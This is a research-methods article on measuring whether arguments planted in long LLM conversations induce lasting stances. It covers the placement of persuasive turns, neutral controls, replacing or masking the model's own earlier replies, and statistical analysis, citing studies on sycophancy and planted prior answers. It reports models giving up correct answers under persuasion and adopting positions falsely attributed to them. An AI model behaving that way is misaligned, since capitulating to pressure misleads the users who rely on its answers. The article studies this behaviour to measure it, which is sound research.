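A persuasive turn can stop making sense when it is moved. A message that opens with "You just said that research should go ahead" makes sense only right after the first probe, and "my second point" sounds odd 1,600 tokens after the first point. Rewriting the message for each placement would solve this but also change the persuasion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies this problem in SycEval, a test of whether models give in to users who object. SycEval compares objections made after the model has answered with objections made beforehand. Objections made beforehand have to name an answer, and the later ones don't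 name any, so the wording changes along with the timing.

The safer approach is to write each persuasive exchange so that it introduces its own subject and refers to nothing before it, and to use the same wording in every placement. If the first probe is forked, it doesn't have to stay next to the argument. As with the filler, the experimenter should prepare the model's replies to the persuasive turns in advance and use the same ones in every placement. When the persuasive turns move, the filler exchanges stay in order and close the gap, and the same sentence introduces the probe every time. Someone who does not know the hypothesis should then read the places where the pieces join.

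Some topics are easier to argue than others. If geoengineering always came first and school uniforms always last, a difference between topics would look like an effect of position. Each topic should therefore appear in every position. This is easier to arrange with a model than with human subjects, because a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the previous one.

A cheaper design puts three topics in one conversation and rotates them:

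| Conversation | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoengineering | School uniforms | Zoos |
| 2 | School uniforms | Zoos | Geoengineering |
| 3 | Zoos | Geoengineering | School uniforms |

Separate forked probes then measure all three stances, which cuts the number of long conversations by two thirds. But the text around each argument now includes two other attempts at persuasion, which could make the model more likely to agree in general, so this design is best kept for a pilot.

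Each placement also needs its own neutral arm, because without one the persuasive content can appear to have the opposite effect to its real one. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) gave eight models decision problems that measure biases such as anchoring and loss aversion. Each problem came after no user turn, a neutral turn or a turn in which the user showed a bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the biased turn raised the average bias score by 0.051 compared with no turn, but a neutral turn raised it by 0.086, so the biased content itself lowered the score by 0.035.

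### What each explanation predicts

Recency bias predicts that E is lowest when the persuasive turns come at the start and highest when they come at the end. In the spread version, E should fall in between, or be higher if the last exchange has most of the influence. Mid-context neglect predicts that E is high when the turns come at either end and low when they come in the middle. If position has no effect, E is the same in all four versions.

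The test needs a version with the persuasive turns in the middle of the conversation. If it compares only the start and the end and finds no difference, the result fits a symmetrical U-shaped curve as well as a flat line. Spreading the turns through the conversation does not fill this gap if some of them fall at the very beginning and end, because any neglect of the middle would not affect those turns.

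### One-sided turns among fifty

The accumulated message effect, or AMEL, is a change in a model's judgments that depends on earlier judgments in the conversation. A researcher measured it in 2026 with 84,088 calls to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production or an online comment was appropriate. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly balanced.

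For a one-sided history, the bias score is:

Bias score = rate of the history's main verdict after that history − rate of the same verdict in a fresh conversation

Each rate comes from ten answers. After a history of mostly "no" verdicts, a score of +0.20 would mean that "no" became 20 percentage points more common, and −0.20 would mean that it became 20 points less common.

The placement test used two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, with 21 code-review items and 1,260 calls. Each 50-turn conversation contained five turns from a mostly "no" history and 45 balanced turns. The five turns came first, last or spaced roughly evenly from the first turn to the last. The table also includes three histories in which placement was not varied, for the same models and type of item.

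| History | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Five one-sided turns at the start of fifty | −0.36 |
| Five one-sided turns at the end of fifty | −0.39 |
| Five one-sided turns spread through fifty | −0.38 |
| Five one-sided turns alone | −0.32 |
| Fifty one-sided turns | −0.39 |
| Fifty balanced turns | −0.38 |

A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores across several groups, found no evidence of a difference between the three placements (H = 0.19, p = 0.91). Five one-sided turns also had about as much effect as fifty. From these results, the researcher concluded that position does not matter.

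The balanced history makes that conclusion much weaker. Although it favoured neither verdict, it scored −0.30 in GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 in Llama, an average of about −0.38. If it serves as the neutral arm, the five one-sided turns add almost nothing in any placement. The placement test therefore provides little evidence about position, because the one-sided content had hardly any effect that position could change.

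By the write-up's own formula, a negative score means a shift away from the history's verdict, but the write-up mostly treats it as a shift towards that verdict. In one of its examples, a model rejected a comment ten times out of ten in fresh conversations and accepted it ten times out of ten after a mostly "no" history, for a score of −1.00. In fresh conversations, the two models gave "yes" a probability of only 0.13 and 0.14 on the code items, so "no" could not have risen by 36 points. The models in the placement test had therefore almost certainly moved away from the verdict they kept seeing.

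Judging other items seems to have shifted the scores. Fifty factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, shifted them by only −0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 in Llama. In a stance test, filler that requires the model to make judgments could have a similar effect.

The finding that five turns have as much effect as fifty also does not always hold. It was true on average across the 12 models, but when the researcher measured Llama's probability of answering "yes" directly, fifty turns raised it by 0.04 more than five did after a mostly "no" history, and by 0.13 more after a mostly "yes" one. The experiments did not test histories of one to four turns.

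### A repeated conclusion in a single message

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested placement with text that did persuade. Hunyuan-7B wrote an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered the question correctly on its own, then read the argument and answered again. The persuasion rate is the share of these questions on which Qwen2.5-7B switched to the wrong answer.

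The argument alone had a persuasion rate of 46.3 per cent. Adding Hunyuan's preliminary reasoning raised the rate to 65.8 per cent, but adding meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues then fixed the added text at 362 tokens, the average length of the reasoning. This text combined padding with one to ten copies of a sentence stating the conclusion, with the copies placed at the start, in the middle or at the end.

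| Placement of the conclusion | One copy | Ten copies | Average over one to ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 73.4% | 74.1% | 74.3% |
| Middle | 73.8% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Tail | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.3% |

All 30 combinations of placement and number of copies gave rates between 72.4 and 74.9 per cent. The conclusion added about 11 points to the effect of padding alone, and moving it changed the average by 1 point. The tail was the weakest position by a small margin, the opposite of what recency bias predicts.

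This is a more convincing flat result than AMEL's, but it covers a very small range. The conclusion moved by a few hundred tokens at most, and the argument did not move. Zhao and colleagues also note that they measured the answer given right after the message, which may not reflect a lasting change.

### Why the retrieval curve did not appear

In the retrieval experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth. Neither placement test showed a similar drop, and there are several possible reasons.

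Short inputs can produce large order effects. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions they could answer correctly without help, along with two brief statements, one true and one false. The false statement misled the models in 38.1 per cent of cases when it came first and 3.9 per cent when it came second.

The two statements in that experiment contradicted each other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the false statement with a true one about a different year, place or person, the replacement misled the models in only 0.9 per cent of cases, averaged over both orders. The padding used by Zhao and colleagues did not contradict anything either. A short context may therefore hide position effects mainly when it contains no conflicting text.

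Both placement tests used small models, which can be very sensitive to position. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) put one negative film review in each of ten positions among nine positive reviews, whose order stayed the same. In all four sizes of Qwen-2.5 tested, the negative review had more influence when it came first or last than when it was in the middle, most clearly in the smallest model.

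In the same experiment, the effect appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to each rating from 0 to 9, but not in the single rating they chose. A stance test that records one answer per conversation could therefore miss a similar effect. Reading the answer probabilities, or repeating each probe many times, makes it easier to detect.

Low statistical power is a serious problem for AMEL. In the balanced condition, individual item scores had a standard deviation of about 0.42. With 42 combinations of model and item in each placement, the standard error of a difference between two placements is about 0.09. A test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 0.26, or two thirds of the entire shift. The test could easily have missed a drop as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Comparing each item with itself across placements would have been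 more sensitive.

Low statistical power is unlikely to explain the other flat result. Zhao and colleagues started with nearly 10,000 questions and kept those the model first answered correctly. Even with only 5,000 such questions, each persuasion rate would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

Using several persuasive turns can hide the effect of position. If one turn is enough to change the answer, the answer can still change when the model fails to use several others. Suppose a model uses each turn with a probability of 90 per cent in a good position and 50 per cent in a poor one. With a single turn, position makes a difference of 40 percentage points. With five turns, if the model uses each one independently of the others, the chance of using at least one is nearly 100 per cent in the good position and 97 per cent in the poor one.

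In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models web documents that opposed their first answers to disputed questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. When an answer flipped, it took an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. Saturation could therefore hide position effects in a stance test with many persuasive turns. It explains the results of Zhao and colleagues less well, because even a single copy of the conclusion worked equally well in all three places.

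In a retrieval test, the answer is in one passage, and a model that overlooks that passage can't find the answer elsewhere. In AMEL's histories, every turn is another example of the same activity, so the model can pick up the pattern from any part of the conversation. The strong effect of the balanced history supports this explanation. An argued stance probably lies between the two cases. Four exchanges that all defend B form a pattern, but the decisive reason may appear in only one of them.

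The order of documents seems to matter when they conflict on a disputed question. Naphade found that models favoured the evidence that came first, though the effect was modest, about 3.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) also report ordering effects in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They showed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true.

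### Placements and lengths still to test

None of these experiments moves a complete argument to different positions in a conversation. Naphade's documents are the closest in subject, but they were presented in a single prompt, averaging about 3,500 words, with no discussion between the model and a user. In a conversation, moving the argument would also move the model's concession to it, which could strengthen the argument's effect.

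The most obvious gap is that no study has placed a continuous block of persuasion in the middle of a long dialogue. AMEL did not test this, and two of the five turns in its spread version were the first and last of the conversation. Longer contexts are also untested. The flat results come from a message of a few hundred tokens and from histories of fifty brief judgments, whereas some recent models begin to miss facts in the middle only when the input is many times longer. No placement test has used a nearly full context window, where the start may lose its advantage.

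A useful next experiment would run the start, middle and end placements at 32,000 tokens, each with its own neutral arm. One hundred topics with five repetitions would take 96 million tokens. The persuasive turns should be weak enough that E, measured straight after them, is about half of what a stronger case produces, because saturation could otherwise hide an effect of position again. A second run could add a short case for A at a fixed place in the filler, since the largest order effects so far have come from texts that contradict each other.

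## Finding which turns carry the stance

A model that accepts an argument usually says so, and its statement stays in the conversation, closer to the probe than the argument is. If the model answers B much later, it may be using the argument, its own statement or both. A placement test doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it treats the persuasive turns as the source of the induced stance. To find out which turns contribute, an experimenter has to remove or block particular ones and check whether the stance effect, E, changes.

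### How restatement shortens the distance

Suppose a user makes a 1,500-token case against research into geoengineering, and the model concedes in a 100-token reply. After 4,000 tokens of filler, the experimenter gives an interim probe, and the model answers B in another 100 tokens. Another 4,000 tokens of filler precede the final probe. The distance d from the argument to the final probe is 8,200 tokens, but the latest statement of B is only 4,000 tokens away.

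More probes make this worse. If the experimenter probes every 2,000 tokens in the same conversation, the model's latest answer is never more than about 2,000 tokens away, however large d becomes. A model that could use only the last 3,000 tokens might still keep answering B by repeating itself, and E would look level at every distance. Even a model that repeats its last answer 95 per cent of the time would stay with B through four more probes in 81 per cent of conversations.

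In the neutral arm, interim probes mostly add copies of A, which may keep the rate of B low there. Restatement can therefore inflate E through both arms. Forked probes prevent both problems, but the model's concession stays in the context, as does any later reply in which it mentions its view. Some researchers elicit such a statement by design, as Jeong and colleagues did when they asked their agents to put the target stance in their own words.

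Experiments on factual questions suggest that models give their own earlier answers special weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, usually with advice from a fictitious second model, and either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the rates were nearly equal, at 33.2 per cent when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

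Simple copying does not explain this. Kumaran and colleagues inserted a wrong first answer in an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and the model changed it 74.5 per cent of the time. A disputed question has no such obvious error to correct, so a model might hold to an earlier stance more firmly than to an earlier mistake.

An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a Yes or a No in the model's previous turn and then asked another question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. Switching the first answer between Yes and No changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of 22 open models, and by 71 points in the other.

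A first Yes often made a second Yes less likely instead. Logic explains some of this, since something that is a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain why, in one Qwen3 model, a first Yes made a second more likely for 12 per cent of question pairs under one system prompt and 81 per cent under another. Rewording the probe therefore doesn't avoid the influence of a restatement, and an experimenter can't assume that this influence always favours B.

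### Four interventions on one conversation

The geoengineering conversation contains an argument, a concession, an interim answer and 8,000 tokens of filler. Suppose the first probe was forked, so A does not appear in the transcript. The model answers B at the final probe in 70 per cent of persuaded conversations. In the neutral arm, where neutral text replaces both the argument and the model's statements, it answers B 20 per cent of the time, so E is 50 points.

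Four interventions can show where those 50 points come from. The first three need only an interface that accepts an edited history, while the fourth needs access to the model's internals.

1. **Delete the model's statements.** Remove the interim probe along with its answer, and cut the concession from the earlier reply. Any saved reasoning that mentions B has to go too.
2. **Replace the statements with neutral text of equal length.** The concession becomes an acknowledgement, and an unrelated exchange takes the place of the interim probe.
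3. **Replace the persuasive turns and keep the statements.** The user now sends a neutral description of geoengineering, but the model still replies that the risks outweigh the benefits.
4. **Block attention to chosen turns.** The text stays the same, but later positions can't draw information from the argument.

| Intervention | If E stays near 50 points | If E falls to nearly zero |
|---|---|---|
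| Delete the statements | The argument is enough to produce the stance | The stance needed the statements, or the deletion disrupted the conversation |
| Replace the statements | The argument is enough, at the original length | The stance needed the statements, or the new replies suggest that the model was unconvinced |
| Replace the argument | The statements are enough to produce the stance | The stance needed the argument, or the model discounts a conclusion that has no visible reason |
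| Block the argument | Later text, such as the statements, is enough | The stance needed information from the argument |

Many results will fall between these extremes, and removing one source at a time can be misleading. The second and third interventions, together with the original conversation and the neutral arm, give four combinations. They might produce these rates of B:

| | Statements kept | Statements replaced |
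|---|---|---|
| Argument kept | 70% | 60% |
| Argument replaced | 45% | 20% |

The argument alone raises the rate by 40 points, and the statements alone raise it by 25. Together they raise it by 50 rather than 65, because each can partly substitute for the other. Replacing the statements while keeping the argument therefore lowers the rate by only 10 points, which understates the effect the statements have on their own. A plot of the argument's influence against distance d should use the 40-point effect of the argument alone.

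Deletion is the easiest intervention, but it also shortens the conversation. Here it removes about 200 of 9,700 tokens, but it would remove many more if the model had discussed its new view at length. Deleting a whole reply can also leave two user messages in a row, which is unusual in chat.

Neutral replacements have to fit the conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies in real conversations with Wikipedia passages or code samples of the same length. In one case, the model's next reply apologised for the earlier ones, calling them "unrelated garbage text". Replacements that look like a malfunction may change the model's answer to a stance probe, whether or not the replaced turns carried the stance.

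A judge model had flagged 96 responses in which GPT-5.2 carried over an earlier false fact, faulty code or a misreading of the task. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with other text of equal length, the judge flagged none of the new responses. This shows that the replacement text does not reproduce the errors. It is weaker evidence about how much the original replies contributed, because the researchers selected only flagged responses, and some of those errors might have vanished if the model had answered again with the original replies in place.

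A bland acknowledgement is less conspicuous than a passage from Wikipedia, but if a user presents a long argument and the model replies only "Noted", the exchange may suggest that the model was unmoved. A reply that summarises the argument would avoid this but add another copy of the argument. Running the test with two different neutral replies shows whether their wording matters.

The closest evidence on keeping the statements but removing the argument comes from a study of moral dilemmas. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models a position they did not favour, without arguing for it, and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then chose the planted position over its original one in 91 per cent of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o, 44 per cent when attributed to the user and 17 per cent when attributed to another AI.

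The effect was much weaker in newer models. Five of them adopted the planted position in 12 to 42 per cent of cases when told it was their own previous answer. For GPT-5.4, it made little difference whether the prompt attributed the position to the model itself or to another AI. A bare statement may therefore sustain a stance in some models but have little effect in others. However, the claim here appeared in the user's message, and a statement in the model's own turn might have more effect.

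Wang and Koch also tested whether models kept their adopted positions after an argument for their original answer. Seven of the models each kept between 26 and 47 per cent of these positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86 per cent. But the prompt containing the counter-argument also repeated the planted position, so restatement may also explain some of this apparent persistence.

### Replacing every earlier reply

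*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second intervention on a large scale, using tasks instead of stances. A simulated user revealed each task, such as writing code, querying databases or solving maths problems, in pieces over several turns. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

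Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replacement also made the conversations shorter, which could have caused the improvement. The researchers therefore made a length-matched version by repeating "Acknowledged" until the replacement had as many words as the original reply. They chose 300 conversations for this comparison before seeing any length-matched results, and 264 of them had valid scores in every version.

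| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short replacement minus original | +0.069 | +0.024 to +0.115 |
| Length-matched replacement minus original | +0.068 | +0.027 to +0.110 |
| Length-matched minus short replacement | −0.001 | −0.039 to +0.035 |

Restoring the length left the improvement intact, so most of it probably came from removing what the model had written. The interval in the last row still allows for a length effect of almost 0.04 in either direction, which is more than half of the improvement. The lengths also match only approximately, because the researchers counted words instead of tokens. The filler repeats a single word, sometimes hundreds of times, and such repetition can change a model's answers by itself.

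The average combines large gains and losses. Among tasks that a model either passes or fails, the short replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149. A model's earlier replies can evidently contain useful work as well as mistakes.

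In these conversations the user's messages supplied the task, just as they would supply the argument in a stance test. This suggests that a model's own replies could affect a later stance through their content as well as their length. The size of that effect is unknown, because the scores measure whether an answer is right, not whether it agrees with an earlier one. Li and colleagues also caution that a real user would have responded differently to a model that only said "Acknowledged". This matters less in a stance test with scripted messages.

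They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the score, although most replacements changed nothing. A reply's distance from the final request made almost no difference to the effect of replacing it.

Some of these improvements are probably due to chance, since the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. When they ran 60 of the strongest replacements two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A stance test that searches for the decisive turn should therefore also rerun the unedited conversation to show how often the answer changes without any replacement.

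The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the replies that follow the edited one or let the model rewrite them. Li and colleagues let the model rewrite them. In the geoengineering conversation, a model whose concession was removed might then restate B at the interim probe, and the edit would seem to have no effect. Keeping the later replies fixed measures the concession's direct effect on the final answer, while letting the model rewrite them also includes its indirect effect through those replies.

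### Blocking attention to the original statements

With an open model, an experimenter can leave the text unchanged and block attention to part of it, such as the argument. A narrow block applies only while the model answers the probe, so the model can still use information from the argument that is stored in its representations of later tokens, such as those of the concession. A broad block applies to every position after the argument, so the model processes the concession without access to the reasons for it. If E persists under the narrow block but decreases under the broad one, the argument was influencing the answer through later text.

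Masking is a poor control for length, and it can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the blocked content. The comparison condition should therefore mask a passage of equal length elsewhere in the conversation.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) used such controls on eight open models. In the conversations, users asked for services such as finding a restaurant, and the researchers looked at details that the user had given at least three turns earlier and the system had not repeated. A broad block on the user's original words cut the share of correct details from 47–61 per cent, depending on the model, to 20–24 per cent. Control blocks of equal length changed it by less than one percentage point.

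Dokme and Heck also examined what happens when the user changes a detail, for example from a restaurant in the north of a city to one in the centre. At the update and on each of the next four turns, they blocked either the original mention of the old value or the original mention of the new one. Their measure starts from the model's preference for the old value:

z = log P(old value) − log P(new value)

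They then calculated how much each mention supported its own value, and subtracted one result from the other:

- C_old = z − z with the old mention blocked
- C_new = z with the new mention blocked − z
- D = C_new − C_old

For example, suppose z is −6, meaning the model strongly prefers the centre. Blocking the mention of the north lowers z to −10, so C_old is 4. Blocking the mention of the centre raises z to 5, so C_new is 11. D is then 7, and the positive sign means the model depends more on the new mention.

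The table gives D for four of the eight models.

| Turns after the update | Updates measured | Qwen-7B | Qwen-72B | Llama-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 727 | +16.62 | +19.21 | +8.58 | +8.42 |
| 1 | 532 | +1.50 | +3.14 | −0.23 | −1.68 |
| 2 | 498 | +0.85 | +1.68 | −0.85 | −2.02 |
| 3 | 428 | +0.00 | +0.93 | −1.13 | −2.86 |
| 4 | 334 | −0.32 | +0.46 | −1.72 | −2.99 |

At the update, all eight models depended much more on the new mention than on the old one, and most of that difference was gone one turn later. By the fourth turn, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

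Dokme and Heck warn against concluding from this that the models return to the old value. They blocked only the original mentions, so any later restatement of the new value stayed visible and could make its first mention less necessary. The sample also shrank from 727 updates to 334, so the later rows cover a different set of conversations.

Both mentions can still matter when D is near zero. Four turns after the update, C_old was still between 4.73 and 11.59 in every model, so for Qwen-7B, whose D was close to zero, the new mention must have had about as much influence as the old one.

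In a stance test, the first answer A would correspond to the old value, and the argument for B to the new one. The results suggest that a visible A could keep influencing the answer long after the model has accepted B. They also suggest that, within a turn or two, the argument could stop influencing the answer more than A does, even while the model continues to answer B. Both inferences come from requests where the user has the authority to change a detail. A persuasive argument has no such authority, and the model may weigh it against its first view.

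An experimenter could test the role of restatement directly by blocking the argument alone, then the model's statements alone, and then both. If E persists under each single block but drops sharply when both are blocked, either source alone was enough to sustain it. If E persists even when both are blocked, something else in the conversation must favour B, such as a change in the model's replies during the filler.

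Measuring how much attention a turn receives cannot replace blocking the turn. Li and colleagues found that replacing some of Qwen3-14B's replies improved the score while replacing others changed nothing, and the amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish the two groups.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces persuasion on factual multiple-choice questions to a few attention heads in the middle layers, which copy whichever option they attend to. Earlier heads respond to persuasive keywords and redirect that attention to the wrong option. If stances work similarly, an experimenter could block the argument in those heads only and disturb much less of the model.

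Armstrong found a comparable target for the model's own answers. Removing a single direction from the model's internal states, across a band of layers, eliminated at least 83 per cent of an earlier answer's effect on the next answer in every model. But in a few models, removing it also changed many answers to questions asked on their own. Before using this method in a stance test, an experimenter should check that it doesn't change the neutral arm's answers.

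## Analysing and interpreting the results

A claim that a stance lasted or faded depends on comparing stance effects, and each stance effect, E, is itself a difference between two rates. In the invented example below, one model answers the probe in each of the five layouts described earlier, with 400 persuaded and 400 neutral conversations per layout. The table gives the share of each group that end in the target stance, B.

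| Layout (invented data) | Filler | Persuaded arm | Neutral arm | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8,000 tokens after the persuasion | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 8,000 before | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4,000 on each side | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 8,000 on each side | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

### Splitting the fall into parts

E falls by 0.26 from layout 1 to layout 2. Layout 3 is as long as layout 2 but keeps the persuasive turns next to the probe, and its E is 0.44. E is therefore 0.06 lower when only length is added, and another 0.20 lower when the persuasive turns are also moved away from the probe. If the straight-line model holds and neither a longer lead nor a longer context strengthens the stance, 8,000 tokens of distance lowers E by between 0.20 and 0.26.

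The neutral arm matters even here, where its rate changed little. The filler raised the neutral rate from 0.20 to 0.24, so an experimenter who looked only at the persuaded arm would have seen a fall of 0.22, when the difference between the arms fell by 0.26.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p from n independent answers as √(p(1 − p)/n). A contrast between two effects involves four rates, and their variances add up. For layouts 1 and 2:

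SE = √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 400] ≈ 0.045

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.09, on either side of the estimate.

| Contrast between effects | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 minus 2 | The whole fall | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Layout 3 minus 2 | Moving the persuasion from the end to the start | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
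| Layout 1 minus 3 | Adding filler in front | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Average of 2 and 3, minus 4 | A dip in the middle | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Fall from 3 to 5, minus fall from 1 to 2 | Extra loss without the opening position | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.10 |

The data support the conclusion that filler after the persuasion weakens the stance effect, and does so more than the same filler placed before it. It remains unclear whether filler before the persuasion has any effect and whether the middle is a weak position. There is no sign of primacy bias, but the interval for it is so wide that a sizeable bias could be present. The stance is still present in layout 2, since the interval for E there runs from 0.18 to 0.30.

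### Ceilings and log-odds

A rate cannot exceed 1, so the same influence changes it less when it is already high. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, have no such limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 0.50 to 0.73, but a rate of 0.90 only to 0.96.

Psychologists have met this problem in experiments where people judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. The effect usually looks largest for ambiguous statements. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, examined a model in which repetition adds the same amount to every statement's underlying plausibility. With one setting of that model, repetition raises the rate at which people call a statement true from 50 to 79 per cent, but adds only 2 points if the rate is already 98 per cent. After reanalysing two earlier studies, they concluded that a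 constant effect on the underlying scale could explain the uneven effect on the observed rates.

In a stance test, filler can create the same illusion by changing the neutral rate. Suppose persuasion always adds 2.23 to the log-odds of B. If the neutral rate is 0.20, the persuaded rate is 0.70 and E is 0.50. If some filler raises the neutral rate to 0.60, the persuaded rate becomes 0.93 and E drops to 0.33, even though persuasion still adds 2.23 to the log-odds.

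The invented data pass this check. In log-odds, the stance effects in layouts 1, 2 and 3 are 2.23, 1.07 and 1.93. The effect falls by 1.16 from layout 1 to layout 2; 0.30 of this fall appears with added length and 0.86 with the move away from the probe. The intervals for the whole fall (0.72 to 1.60) and for the move (0.42 to 1.29) exclude zero, but the interval for added length (−0.15 to 0.76) includes it. On either scale, about a quarter of the fall accompanies added length.

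When the two scales disagree, the data cannot show which is right, so the experimenter should report both. Readers of published work should check which scale an analysis used. *Non-significant p-values?* explains that a logistic regression with no interaction term still implies unequal differences between rates. A paper could therefore report no interaction between persuasion and distance even though E shrinks with distance in its data.

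### Repeated runs on the same topics

The standard error of 0.045 assumes that the 400 runs in each cell are independent. But they might come from 40 topics with ten runs each, and ten conversations about geoengineering will resemble one another. Miller found that accounting for grouping of this kind tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the contrast separately for each topic, average the results, and take the standard error from their spread. Every topic appears in every layout, so a topic on which the model always favours B adds nothing to the spread. The spread then reflects only how much topics differ in the change in their stance effect between layouts.

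Suppose the true difference between layouts 3 and 2 averages 0.20 but varies across topics with a standard deviation of 0.30. The number of topics then matters more than the number of runs:

| Design, 400 runs per cell | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.045 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 40 topics, 10 runs each | 0.065 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| 8 topics, 50 runs each | 0.115 | −0.07 to 0.47 |

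With eight topics, the conclusion no longer holds. Even unlimited runs on the same eight topics would only reduce the standard error to 0.106.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of how a run of earlier verdicts affects the next one, shows how large the correction for repeated scores from the same items can be. Its 8,387 bias scores came from only 63 items, and Temkit estimated that they carried as much information as about 870 independent scores. For content moderation, an ordinary test gave a p-value below one in ten million, but when Temkit resampled whole items, the confidence interval for the same effect just reached zero.

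Whether to count the variation between topics depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Similarly, an experimenter who claims only that a stance faded on these eight topics can ignore how the topics were chosen, but one who claims that induced stances fade in general has to include the variation between topics.

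The wording of the probe, the set of filler texts and the model that scores free-text answers also add errors, which more topics won't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in tests of safety and political ideology. In the safety test, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. Those shares will differ in a stance test, so a small pilot that varies each choice is the best guide to where extra effort should go.

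### When "no difference" is a finding

The interval for the effect of added length runs from −0.03 to 0.15. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of 0.15, more than half of the total fall, so it would be a mistake to report that length made no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, says researchers often make this error and recommends testing whether an effect is small enough to disregard.

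The experimenter chooses an equivalence margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, they do so if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.10, a fifth of the starting effect. The 90 per cent interval for the effect of added length is −0.01 to 0.13. It includes zero and extends past the margin, so the data neither establish a difference nor rule out one larger than the margin. The same is true of layouts 2 and 5. Their effects differ by only 0.03, but the interval for that difference is −0.05 to 0.11.

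A margin of 0.15 would have turned both results into findings of no important difference, so the experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Kaplan acknowledges not doing this for the reference values in the study of behavioural drift. The experimenter also has to justify the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where the margin is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the point at which patients start to say that they feel slightly better. For a stance test, the margin could be the smallest change that would alter a decision about how to use the model.

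Narrower margins require many more runs. If the true difference is zero and the runs are independent, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence within 0.10 requires about 700 runs per cell. A margin of 0.05 requires about 2,800.

### Reading a recall check

Suppose the experimenter adds a recall check to the persuaded arm of layout 2, in a separate branch of each conversation. The model reports the argument correctly in 60 per cent of conversations. It answers B in 62 per cent of those conversations and 27 per cent of the others, which gives the overall rate of 0.48.

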